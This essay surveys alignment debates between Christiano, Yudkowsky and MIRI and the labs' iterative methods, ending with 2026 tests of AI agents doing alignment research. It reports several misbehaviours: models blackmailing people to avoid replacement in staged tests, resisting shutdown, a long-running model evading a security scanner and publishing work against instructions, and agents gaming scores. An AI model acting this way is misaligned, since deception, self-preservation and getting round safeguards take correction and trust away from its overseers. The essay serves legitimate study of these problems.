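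Another reader, in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that Christiano's work had either achieved nothing for safety, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous AI, because they would not have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot, and that this is the main effect anyone has in science. This is right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. He needed to show that alignment researchers gained more from having RLHF early than the world lost from having better products early.

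Christiano's own best argument against developing RLHF early is that alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to do it and spent the time on approaches that worked better at a smaller scale. The case for starting early was that the next steps could begin early too, but for several years they mostly couldn't. He had expected methods such as debate and splitting up questions to start working in interesting ways on language models with a few billion weights, and he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did not go well with GPT-3 and began to succeed only with later models.

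### Whether it hid the problem

A second complaint was that RLHF teaches a model to avoid what looks bad rather than what is bad, which removes the visible problems and with them the pressure to find a real solution. Christiano accepted that some bad behaviour looks fine, but argued that researchers could still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers whose mistakes stronger overseers could catch. He thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of the failures that mattered, in which a model misleads or overpowers the people judging it. He also thought that developers without RLHF would have tried "a thousand other hacks" before looking for deeper solutions.

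He was probably right about the developers. A company with a rude chatbot wants to fix it quickly and will use whatever works. His answer is less reassuring about users and regulators, since most of them see only the corrected version.

Other critics thought RLHF was more dangerous than imitation. They argued that a model that only imitates human writing will mostly do things that people might do, while a model trained to earn high ratings may find strategies that no person would use. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models, though he was unsure and wanted experiments. He also pointed out that most of the changes his critics disliked in chatbots had already appeared when developers trained them to imitate good answers, before any reinforcement learning. But he took seriously the possibility that a model selected for high reward might take power from people to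 get that reward.

The last complaint was that the whole approach was hopeless, so a first step along it was worthless and distracted people from better ideas. Christiano agreed that this would be a powerful argument if true. But nearly all the reasons he had heard for expecting failure applied to AI beyond human level, and nobody could say how far beyond. He called it "a completely open empirical question" whether a model would learn to deceive its trainers despite simple precautions. He thought the existing arguments could justify a 50 percent chance that it would, but not a 90 percent chance.

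## The case for theory first, and who was expected to supply it

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI were much more confident than Christiano that training on human judgement would fail once AI became powerful enough. In *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's research leadership put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervened soon and forcefully. They thought alignment was possible, but that developers were attempting it without understanding how minds work and that nobody would reach that understanding in time.

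In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that he would settle for an AI that could carry out an enormous feat of engineering with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also guessed that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that had turned out to work.

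### Rockets without Newton

MIRI's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue by Yudkowsky, is set in a world where people have aeroplanes but not calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at an institute that shares MIRI's initials, worries that nobody knows how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso, a sceptic, would point the rocket at the Moon and steer along the way. Beth answers that the right path may not involve pointing at the Moon, and that steering fins may stop working high up.

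Her institute is studying a cannonball. On a perfectly round Earth with no air, how fast would an ideal cannon have to fire a ball for it to circle for ever? Alfonso objects that nobody will ever travel by cannon. Beth agrees, but anyone who knew enough to land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball question easy, so it is alarming that nobody can answer it. With Newton's laws, the answer takes one line. Gravity, g, has to supply exactly the acceleration that bends the ball's path into a circle of the Earth's radius R, so

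v² / R = g, which gives v = √(gR) ≈ √(9.8 × 6,400,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Alfonso also suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty. She replies that a theorem about a rocket in a vacuum could never guarantee a real flight, and that she only wants to get past "an approximately 0% chance of success". She might give a design an 85 percent chance under the best conditions if it clearly ought to work in a simplified setting, but roughly zero if the only argument for it is that nobody has shown why it would fail. Christiano was closer to Beth than to Alfonso on this point, since his method at ARC was to look for ways to break a proposal on paper.

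The dialogue explains MIRI's view clearly, but it can't show that AI is like rocketry before Newton. Aeroplanes are an obvious counterexample. A reader of a later MIRI essay pointed out that the Wright brothers started from the published theory of flight, found much of it wrong, and built gliders and collected their own measurements. They worked out how to control an aircraft once they had one good enough to practise on. MIRI's answer depends on the claim that the first critical attempt with superintelligence has to succeed because nobody would be able to learn from a failure.

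### What MIRI studied

MIRI's equivalents of the cannonball were simplified questions about reasoning and choice. One group of these questions was called embedded agency. Textbook theory treats an agent as separate from its surroundings, like someone playing a video game, but a real AI runs on a computer inside the world it reasons about and may be able to rewrite itself.

This raises the question of how an agent could build a successor that keeps its goals, and whose own successors keep them too. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It has to trust the successor's proofs. But according to a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955, for any statement P,

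if a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true", it can already prove P

A mathematical system that could prove all its own proofs correct could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent can therefore safely vouch only for a successor that uses weaker mathematics, so each generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle and looked for ways round it.

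Another subject was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. The trillionth digit of π either is or isn't 7, so the theory allows only a probability of 1 or 0, although anyone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say one in ten. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method that solves much of this problem in principle, though it is far too slow to use. It sets probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no reasonably fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

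MIRI also worked on decision theory. For example, suppose two copies of one program must each choose whether to cooperate. They get £2 each if both cooperate and £1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets £3. Whatever the other copy does, refusing pays £1 more, so by the usual reasoning both refuse and get £1. But identical programs with identical information will make the same choice, and a program that took this into account would cooperate and get £2. MIRI wanted a general theory of when such reasoning is correct.

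People often asked what disaster this research would prevent. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, an essay MIRI published in 2015, explains that the researchers were confused about basic things and wanted to be less so. They did not have in mind a particular AI that would fail for lack of a theory of logical uncertainty. As a benchmark, they asked whether anyone could program an imaginary, extremely powerful computer to make as much diamond as possible. They thought that doing so would complete a large share of alignment research. The difficulty is getting the program to pursue diamond itself rather than, say, whatever makes its sensors report diamond.

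Some of this was good mathematics, but it concerned idealised agents, and developers meanwhile built powerful AI without any such theory. MIRI could still be right, because it claimed that people need theory to aim an AI, whether or not they need it to build one. Still, it is hard to name a trained network that this work has made safer.

### Why good behaviour in training is weak evidence

MIRI's case against relying on training, which does not depend on its mathematical work, is that developers can safely train an AI only where its mistakes do no great harm. They then have to hope that the good behaviour carries over to situations where the AI could do enormous harm. Yudkowsky saw little reason to expect this.

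Nate Soares, who ran MIRI from 2015 to 2023, imagines in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that people are thinking of making Bob dictator of their country. They first make him mock dictator of their town and watch whether he abuses his power. Because Bob knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or refuse him the job, his good conduct is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

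The reasoning is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an AI is either aligned or only pretending to be. After it passes some tests,

new odds that it is aligned = old odds × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if pretending)

Suppose an aligned AI passes every test, while an AI that only pretends to be aligned has a one in ten chance of failing each test, independently of the others. The pretender's chance of passing 20 tests is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so 20 passes multiply the odds that an AI is aligned by about eight. If the pretender fails only one test in a thousand, 20 passes raise those odds by about 2 percent. Tests can therefore be quite informative about today's models, which researchers often catch cheating, but nearly useless for a system clever enough to recognise a test.

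Good behaviour in training can mislead developers even when the model isn't pretending. Yudkowsky argued that training corrects beliefs much more thoroughly than goals. A false belief causes mistakes in many situations, which the algorithm can correct, but a wrong goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training causes no mistakes there to correct. In his words, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Like Christiano, he pointed to human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced a species that invented contraception.

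Yudkowsky thought corrigibility would be especially fragile, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. He compared training an AI to accept shutdown with taking a system that has learned arithmetic and teaching it that 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. The exception might hold on the training problems, but he expected it to break on new ones. MIRI had tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown.

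MIRI made the general point in 2025 that developers grow AI systems rather than design them. Developers can reward what a model does, but they have no reliable way to give it a particular goal or check that it has that goal. Similarly, a tiger trained not to eat its keeper has learned to associate certain acts with the whip, but has not come to care whether the keeper lives.

### Christiano's reply

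Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* two weeks later in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and accepted much of its argument. He thought AI might well take power from people permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He also agreed that a sufficiently capable AI could have any of many different motives and still behave well in training, because doing so would preserve its influence.

Yudkowsky imagined developers training a weak system and then relying on a far stronger one, but Christiano expected them to keep training as their systems gradually improved, so that no single step would be very large. Christiano also thought Yudkowsky often slid from saying that the critical attempt must succeed to saying that nothing beforehand could teach anyone much about alignment.

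Yudkowsky guessed that around half the alignment problems of superintelligence would first appear after AI had begun to deceive its developers, who might therefore never see them. Christiano replied that researchers could deliberately produce deception early and study it. Once they had solved it, they could study the other problems, which would make no difference if deception remained unsolved. This is a good answer if laboratory deception resembles the real thing, but Yudkowsky doubted that it would.

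Christiano also thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because developers choose what to train for. He expected that careful people could breed humans to be friendly and accept correction across the present range of human ability, though this might fail far beyond that range. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician long associated with MIRI, objected that a breeder could start from friendly humans who already exist, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI. The humans might also learn to game the breeder's tests.

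Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about what aligned AI would be for. Yudkowsky thought that aligning a weak system would achieve little, since a less careful company would build a dangerous one soon afterwards. He thought somebody had to align a system powerful enough for a "pivotal act" that would stop everyone else. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he said he did not advocate it. Christiano called the idea misguided. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, including by doing alignment research and by demonstrating the risk convincingly. He also thought that a company planning to impose its will on the world would rightly look like a threat to existing governments.

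Christiano was not much impressed by MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility. Few people had worked on alignment, and he doubted that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely. He thought the problem might well be very hard, but nobody yet knew. He seems right about the formula, since one small group's failure is weak evidence of what a whole field could do.

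Kosoy reviewed the exchange in December 2023 and called the two camps Prosers and Poets, deliberately silly names meant to keep anyone from taking them too seriously as tribes. Prosers, named after prosaic alignment, expect gradual progress and want to learn from experiments. Poets expect sudden jumps and want to solve problems on paper before they appear. She traced many of the disagreements to different views of how suddenly AI would improve.

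She counted herself a Poet but agreed with Christiano that Yudkowsky was overconfident. She also thought Christiano had missed one of Yudkowsky's best points. If a rocket's designers overlook something, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to use less fuel than expected. A good future is also a narrow target, so not knowing how AI works should make people more worried. That is a strong argument for caution, but it does not justify an estimate of 90 percent. Rocket designers find many of their oversights by testing, and the dispute was about the extent to which AI developers can do the same.

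### The search for one clean algorithm

A short exchange from 2021 suggests that the theorists and Christiano did not differ over whether they wanted a single elegant solution to alignment. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that people should practise alignment on models that already knew more than their users about some narrow subject. She wasn't sure whether one fairly clean algorithm could work at every scale, up to superintelligence, but thought that this practice would help people find it sooner if it existed.

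Yudkowsky answered: "It's not possible. Not for us, anyways." He thought the textbook from the future might contain such an algorithm, but that people would not find it in time, because simple ideas that work reliably take decades to discover. His example was the function that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than 1/4. The signal that training sends back through ten layers of sigmoids shrinks by a factor of at least

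4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

unless large weights make up for it. The modern replacement, called ReLU, is just max(x, 0). Its slope is 1 for any positive input, so the signal passes through undiminished. It is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to adopt it. Yudkowsky expected people to face superintelligence with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

A reader replied that discoveries depend on luck. If an idea takes decades on average and people have only years, there might still be a 10 to 20 percent chance of finding it. For example, with an average wait of 30 years and the same chance of success every year, the probability of finding it within five years is

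1 − e^(−5/30) ≈ 0.15

Someone else pointed out that a clean algorithm would probably need several such ideas. If it needed three independent ones, the probability would fall to 0.15³, or about 0.3 percent, and it would be lower still if each idea built on the one before. The first reader conceded the point. These estimates are based on ideas turning up at random, so they may be too low if researchers know roughly where to look.

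Yudkowsky believed that a clean solution existed but did not expect anyone to find it. Most of MIRI's work aimed at understanding the problem. In Yudkowsky's dialogue "The Rocket Alignment Problem", Beth repeatedly tells Alfonso that her mathematics is not a rocket design. MIRI's attempt to find a formula for corrigibility came closest to a search for a clean solution, but it covered only one property of an agent.

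Christiano was looking for a general procedure. In an exchange on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others wrote about alignment, Christiano argued that before solving particular parts of the problem by hand, researchers should check that they could turn every part into a learning problem. He thought this was feasible for nearly all of it. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could test which of them was right until it was too late.

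But Christiano wrote in 2022 that his research dealt with cases where almost everything goes wrong, and that much of the hope for survival came from easier cases. So nobody in this dispute thought that humanity's only chance was to find one clean algorithm. The contrast between messy feedback and a single algorithm better describes how laboratory practice differed from Christiano's research than how Christiano differed from MIRI.

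### From theory to a halt

MIRI eventually stopped putting theory first in its own work, and Soares explained much of the reasoning. He expected the inside of a trained network to be a horrifying mess. He thought anyone who untangled it well enough to aim the network at a chosen goal would also see how to make it more capable, and that the gains in capability would come sooner. Developing a science of minds while companies were racing each other might therefore bring disaster closer. He didn't think AI assistants would solve this problem, because he expected them to be useful for building stronger AI long before they were useful for aligning it.

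Soares also doubted that officials could tell which laboratories had a real solution. One company would report that its model rarely said bad words, another that its model had passed a test for deception, and a third that its AIs would inform on one another. He expected no company to give the honest answer, that nobody understood these systems well enough to proceed. He concluded that people should "stop entirely" and look for another route to a good future, such as copying human minds onto computers.

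The theory-first view had a serious difficulty as a practical plan. It required everybody else to wait for the theory, and a mathematics institute can't make them wait.

Yudkowsky and Soares had also come to feel that their own research had failed, and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was "very unlikely" to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction. But ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss the danger, so in 2023 MIRI had turned towards policy and communications, while continuing some research. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the aim was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

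By 2025 MIRI thought alignment might take several generations of researchers. It wanted governments to build an "off switch" by tracking the hardware needed for advanced AI and confining work on it to a limited number of monitored sites. Many readers of Bourgon's update welcomed the change, but one thought MIRI would have little political influence and would only discourage people from doing technical research.

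The change also means that "theory-first" does not quite fit Yudkowsky's later position. When Kosoy classed him as a Poet, he replied that he did not expect solutions on paper to work either. His advice to humanity was to "back off and augment", by which he meant to stop building AI and find ways to make humans more intelligent first. When Kosoy asked how the more intelligent humans would solve the problem, Yudkowsky said they could solve it however they liked.

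Another reader thought this was the laboratories' plan to leave alignment to future AI, with enhanced humans in place of the AI. The two plans are similar, though enhanced humans would at least start with human motives. But developers can test and control an AI in ways that nobody would accept for people.

The call for a halt has not ended interest in theory. In online material supplementing their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who try to solve alignment directly usually end up proposing to understand much more about intelligence. A critic who quotes this passage in *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* thought the pair had tried to address mainstream AI research but were still thinking in MIRI's older terms, in which AI improves very suddenly and pursues a neatly defined goal.

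### Who could do the work

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was nearly as pessimistic about the people working on alignment as about the problem. He wrote that most of them chose problems on which they could appear to succeed, and that another billion dollars would mostly produce noise. In his view, a core alignment researcher had to be able to write his list from scratch, without prompting, and reading it was not enough. He thought it was a bad sign that after 21 years he was still the one writing it, and that humanity had "only one gamepiece that can do that".

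Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares held a simple "great man" theory of science. Yudkowsky did not think things ought to depend on him, and wrote that he had tried very hard to find a replacement before his health got worse. He thought that in a world likely to survive, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead, and it would be ordinary for clever people to point out ways the world might end. Soares hoped for several teams with competing theories, and for a scientific consensus that officials could follow.

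They did believe that very few people had the necessary judgement. Yudkowsky doubted that money could buy it, because someone who became famous in a field where results can quickly be judged right or wrong might do badly in one where they can't, and the people paying might not notice. He had slightly more hope for large rewards for good work already done. MIRI raised the same difficulty about a government crash programme. Whoever ran it would need to recognise real experts among many people with strong incentives to overrate their own ideas.

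Christiano thought the list in *AGI Ruin* mostly reflected Yudkowsky's interests and his abilities as a writer. He pointed out that ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge described at least ten difficulties as serious as the twenty or so technical ones in *AGI Ruin*, and that about half of those ten were not on Yudkowsky's list.

Evan Hubinger made a similar point in the comments on *AGI Ruin*, quoting earlier writing that he thought had covered the same material. Yudkowsky invited him to name difficulties the list had left out, and Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for inspecting a finished model might not show that it was safe, because the model could have hidden its deception with something like encryption. Yudkowsky urged him to write up more of them, but said his own list was meant to cover more central problems. Kosoy, too, thought the remark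 about one gamepiece was quite overstated.

Yudkowsky's test was a poor one, because someone who would have written the same list unprompted probably thinks much as he does, and the field may have a greater need for people who would write a different list.

Christiano also questioned how well Yudkowsky understood the way research gets done. Yudkowsky had expected real AI to come from a small group and not from a large industry, and the leading models have come from very large companies. Christiano himself tended to think of progress as the sum of many small contributions. In his conversation with AI Impacts, he supposed that a better-informed field with a good theoretical picture might cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 percent to 5. One extra researcher might easily contribute a thousandth of that, which comes to

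0.05 × 0.001 = 1 in 20,000

He thought this was a good result for one person's work. The estimate assumes that contributions accumulate, as they generally do in a field where people can tell which results are right.

Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that alignment might not be entirely like that. Companies can sell valuable AI without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it. For some of the biggest questions, he expected researchers to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning.

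The number of people who can usefully work on alignment therefore depends largely on how good the feedback is. If experiments on today's models show which methods will work on stronger ones, thousands of researchers can make progress by trying things and keeping what works. If the results are misleading, the field needs people who can foresee that a method will fail, and hiring other researchers won't help much.

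## The laboratories' case for iteration

How much people can learn from today's models depends partly on which experiments they choose. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed practising on models that know more than their users, an exercise meant to resemble the eventual problem of supervising superintelligence.

Cotra's example was GPT-3 and medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and could probably have given better advice than strangers on Reddit. But when someone asked it a medical question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to know how people with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had.

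Cotra suggested a test called sandwiching, which uses a model that knows more than one group of people but less than another. For instance, people who can't program might train a model to write code. They could use AI assistants that explain technical terms, or split the work up as in HCH, but not anything that came from expert programmers. Researchers would then compare the resulting model with one that experts had trained. If the same tools worked across several subjects and levels of expertise, she saw no particular reason why they should fail as soon as a model overtook the best experts.

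Sandwiching is deliberately harder than the commercial version of the same work, because a company that wanted a good coding model would hire programmers. It also suits people with ordinary engineering skills, whereas conceptual research needs unusual taste. Cotra thought research like sandwiching could absorb a steady 1 or 5 percent of all the effort going into machine learning.

The most serious objection was that a dangerous model might behave well until it had the power to do otherwise, and that practice on medical advice would not reveal this. Cotra accepted that this was a weakness, but she expected smaller betrayals to come first and thought hardly any other research was dealing with the problem better. One reader of *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* pointed out that businesses have faced the sandwiching problem for centuries. When an owner who knows no law hires a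 lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, the contract is usually worse than one written by an owner who is also a lawyer. The warning is fair, but developers can retrain a model or put the same question to a thousand copies of it, which an owner can't do with a lawyer.

A year later, Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* that training a powerful model with ordinary human feedback on a wide range of tasks would probably end in disaster if developers did nothing more. But she remained fairly optimistic about sandwiching.

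### Aligning the next model

Jan Leike, who had proposed recursive reward modelling and managed the book-summarising project with Christiano, turned this attitude into a plan. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), he described a new OpenAI project he led with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They aimed to work out how to align superintelligence within four years, by mid-2027, using a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. They planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as people are, and have it do most of the remaining work.

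Leike told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that researchers at last had an approach "we can actually iterate on". He was optimistic partly because he thought work in many fields, including alignment research, is easier to judge than to produce. Both leaders left OpenAI in May 2024 and the company disbanded the team, but Leike took the idea to Anthropic.

His fullest recent statement is *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). He had become nervous early in 2025, when the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on tests and lied, and he had written his colleagues a worried memo. By his own account, the memo proved too pessimistic. Anthropic's models improved markedly on the company's best measure of alignment between May and September 2025, and again by November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. He concluded that simple fixes work very well.

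Leike thinks people don't have to align superintelligence themselves if they have a model that is as good at alignment research as they are and that they can trust to do it. Alignment researchers can read and understand the model's work because it is in their own field. If people could eventually have worked out how to align superintelligence, a model as capable as they are could too.

The last step is sound, but it doesn't establish how long the work would take, and a model able to solve the problem might still not try. Leike relies on trust to deal with the second difficulty. He also admits that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read what today's models produce. Once they can't, they will be trying to raise a score on a test they can't inspect or fully trust. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, his colleague Evan Hubinger agrees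 that nobody has yet seen how well current methods work on systems smarter than people.

### What Christiano wanted and the laboratories do without

Christiano would discard a training procedure if he could tell a plausible story in which it failed. The laboratories assume that any procedure may eventually fail, and need it to work only until they have a better one. They therefore don't require proof in advance that a method will work on much stronger systems.

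Cotra gave a good reason for lowering the standard. A single procedure that works under the worst assumptions about neural networks may not exist, but there may well be one that works given how networks actually learn. Experiments can find such a procedure, and a theorist who insists on one that works in the worst case may overlook it.

The cost is that every hand-over from one model to the next is another chance to fail. If each of ten hand-overs goes well 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all ten go well is

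0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A fault that somebody notices and repairs before the next hand-over does no lasting damage, so the approach depends heavily on noticing.

Cotra reported in 2021 that Christiano considered this kind of work among the best alignment research that large numbers of people could do, though he thought theory was a better use of his own time. A reader at OpenAI said her proposal was similar to what the company was already doing, "largely thanks to Paul's influence". Christiano differs from the laboratories mostly over how far such work can be trusted. Without a procedure known to be dependable, outsiders can judge a company only by its record. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he urged outsiders to judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

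### A critic of all three

Leopold Aschenbrenner complained in 2023 that nobody had a serious plan. He estimated that 300 people worldwide worked on alignment, against perhaps 100,000 on machine learning. OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman models had about seven people, in a company of 400.

Aschenbrenner respected Christiano but doubted that ARC's mathematics would help, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks. He was even more sceptical of MIRI, because he thought alignment was a machine-learning problem that nobody could solve without working on real models. The laboratories planned to extend RLHF as far as possible, use AI to help with the judging, and then hand over much of the research to AI. Aschenbrenner thought this was the most plausible plan anyone had, which he found embarrassing. He saw it as improvising and hoping,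 which was acceptable as a fallback but not as the main plan.

His best point was that such a plan would probably end with ambiguous evidence about whether a superhuman system was safe. A company would then have to gamble on releasing the system, or hold back one that might have been safe while a rival went ahead.

Aschenbrenner was nevertheless optimistic. He argued that the effort spent on alignment so far would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment proved very little. He wanted billion-dollar projects run by the best machine learning researchers, who would use theory to pick methods that might scale and then test them on real models. One reader replied that such confidence was dangerous because it encouraged companies to keep building in the belief that a solution would arrive.

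OpenAI announced Superalignment a few months later, and Aschenbrenner joined it. The team was much closer to what he had asked for, but it lasted less than a year.

### How developers align a model now

Since InstructGPT, developers' methods have spread well beyond imitation and human comparisons.

People still compare answers. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that people made more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, but a language model judged them.

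Anthropic began to replace human judges in 2022. It gave a model a written list of principles, which it called a constitution, and asked which of two answers fitted them better. It used the model's choices to train the reward model to recognise harmful answers, while people continued to judge helpfulness. Claude's current constitution is much longer and explains the reasons for its rules. OpenAI has a counterpart called the Model Spec.

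Programs score answers to mathematics and coding problems. When work is harder to check, as with a research report, developers can have another model grade it against a list of criteria.

Then they look for faults, which Anthropic does mainly through automated auditing. One model receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that Claude could prevent only by harming people. It tries to draw Claude into misbehaving, and a third model judges the transcript. When researchers find a fault this way, they make training data to correct it. In 2025, for example, models in staged tests were willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. In response, Anthropic wrote examples of good behaviour, scenarios for reinforcement learning and artificial data for the reward model. Leike reported that the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero in tests of its models from Claude Sonnet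 4.5 onwards.

Audits can still mislead if a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more prone to this suspicion, and removed the data. The finished model was less suspicious and better behaved. Leike concluded that suspicion explained only a small part of the improvement, though he couldn't say whether the same was true of other companies' models.

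The leading developers do not publish how much of their training signal comes directly from people, but it is probably a small share. By January 2026 Claude was reading most of the transcripts at Anthropic and writing almost all the research code. People still write the constitution, decide which faults matter and check that the tests measure them. Christiano intended AI assistants to help a person judge each question better, but in current practice AI more often makes the judgement itself, following rules that people wrote, and people check a sample.

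### Repairing a model in use

OpenAI has long argued that releasing models gradually is a safety measure. In a statement of principles quoted by a reader of *On OpenAI's safety and alignment philosophy*, the company calls the steady growth in models' usefulness an advantage, because real use reveals threats and guides the next round of safety research.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a detailed example. Some of the company's staff had been using a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way round, which OpenAI's tests had not predicted. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that the model tended to lose track of its instructions during long tasks, and trained it to keep following them. Finally,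 it added a monitor that follows the whole task and can stop it, because steps that look acceptable individually may add up to something nobody would approve.

When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the new safeguards caught much more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the rest minor. It restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

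This shows that a laboratory can repair a fault it had not foreseen, and it is the best kind of evidence the approach could have at this stage. But the model's openness made the repair easy. In one incident, it had explained in its comments and reasoning that it was evading a security scanner. OpenAI also could not undo everything the model had done. The model had posted some of its work on a public website against instructions, and other people had seen the idea and begun to use it by the time the company withdrew the work. That did little harm in this case, a contest to train small language models quickly.

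Google DeepMind takes a similar position. The approach to AGI safety it published in 2025 assumes that AI will improve without very large sudden jumps, so researchers would be able to test and correct their methods along the way. Its interpretability team's decision to focus on problems where it could measure progress is consistent with this position.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

Leike's plan requires AI that can do alignment research, and in 2026 Anthropic published two substantial tests of whether it can.

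The first concerned a small version of the problem of supervising something cleverer than oneself. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability comes through despite the weak model's mistakes:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is the one the student gets when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80 percent of the time, then a student trained on the teacher's labels that reaches 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

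In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning four known methods. The best method recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, devising methods, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. They recovered 0.97 of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

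The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and saw their score each time, so some of that 0.97 may come from fitting their methods to one particular test. But their best method carried over to two new tasks, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code. Another did well in mathematics but worsened results in code. When the researchers tried one of the more successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) also reports that the agents tried to cheat. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and told the student to choose it and ignore the teacher.

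The second test was closer to the daily work of a laboratory. Chen and colleagues chose ten faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, and set teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to train them out of small open models. For each fault the agents had three to five tests, and their score on a test was the share of the distance to perfection that they closed. The researchers combined these by multiplying them and taking the appropriate root. Closing 50 percent of the distance on one test and 2 percent on another therefore gives

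√(0.50 × 0.02) = 0.10

where an ordinary average would give 0.26. An agent could not do well by fixing one test and neglecting the others.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, and also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on larger models. Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers with experience in AI safety up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, after about six hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150, so a laboratory can afford many attempts.

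A smaller experiment was the most relevant to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data in 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

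Judging by the audit, a model did most of a job that had taken a laboratory a great deal of work. But the audit covered only the ten faults, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on that same audit. The early version had already received some alignment training, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two models were also very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability, so the result is only weak evidence about supervising a much more capable model.

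### Work that nobody can score

In both experiments the agents were trying to raise a measured score. Wen and colleagues concluded that designing tests that agents can't game is replacing having ideas as the difficult part of alignment research. Some faults have no test because nobody has thought of them yet. Others may appear only after days of work, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability.

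Leike doesn't think this is fatal. Researchers can already measure several kinds of alignment work, and can write marking criteria for others. Models with poor research taste can try many things and repeat the most interesting results, and he says decisions of taste take up very little of his team's time. Those decisions may still matter a great deal, since a few of them determine what everyone does for the next six months. Anthropic also spent a good part of 2025 trying to improve models at difficult tasks with no clear right answer, but Leike reports that it made little progress and doesn't really know why.

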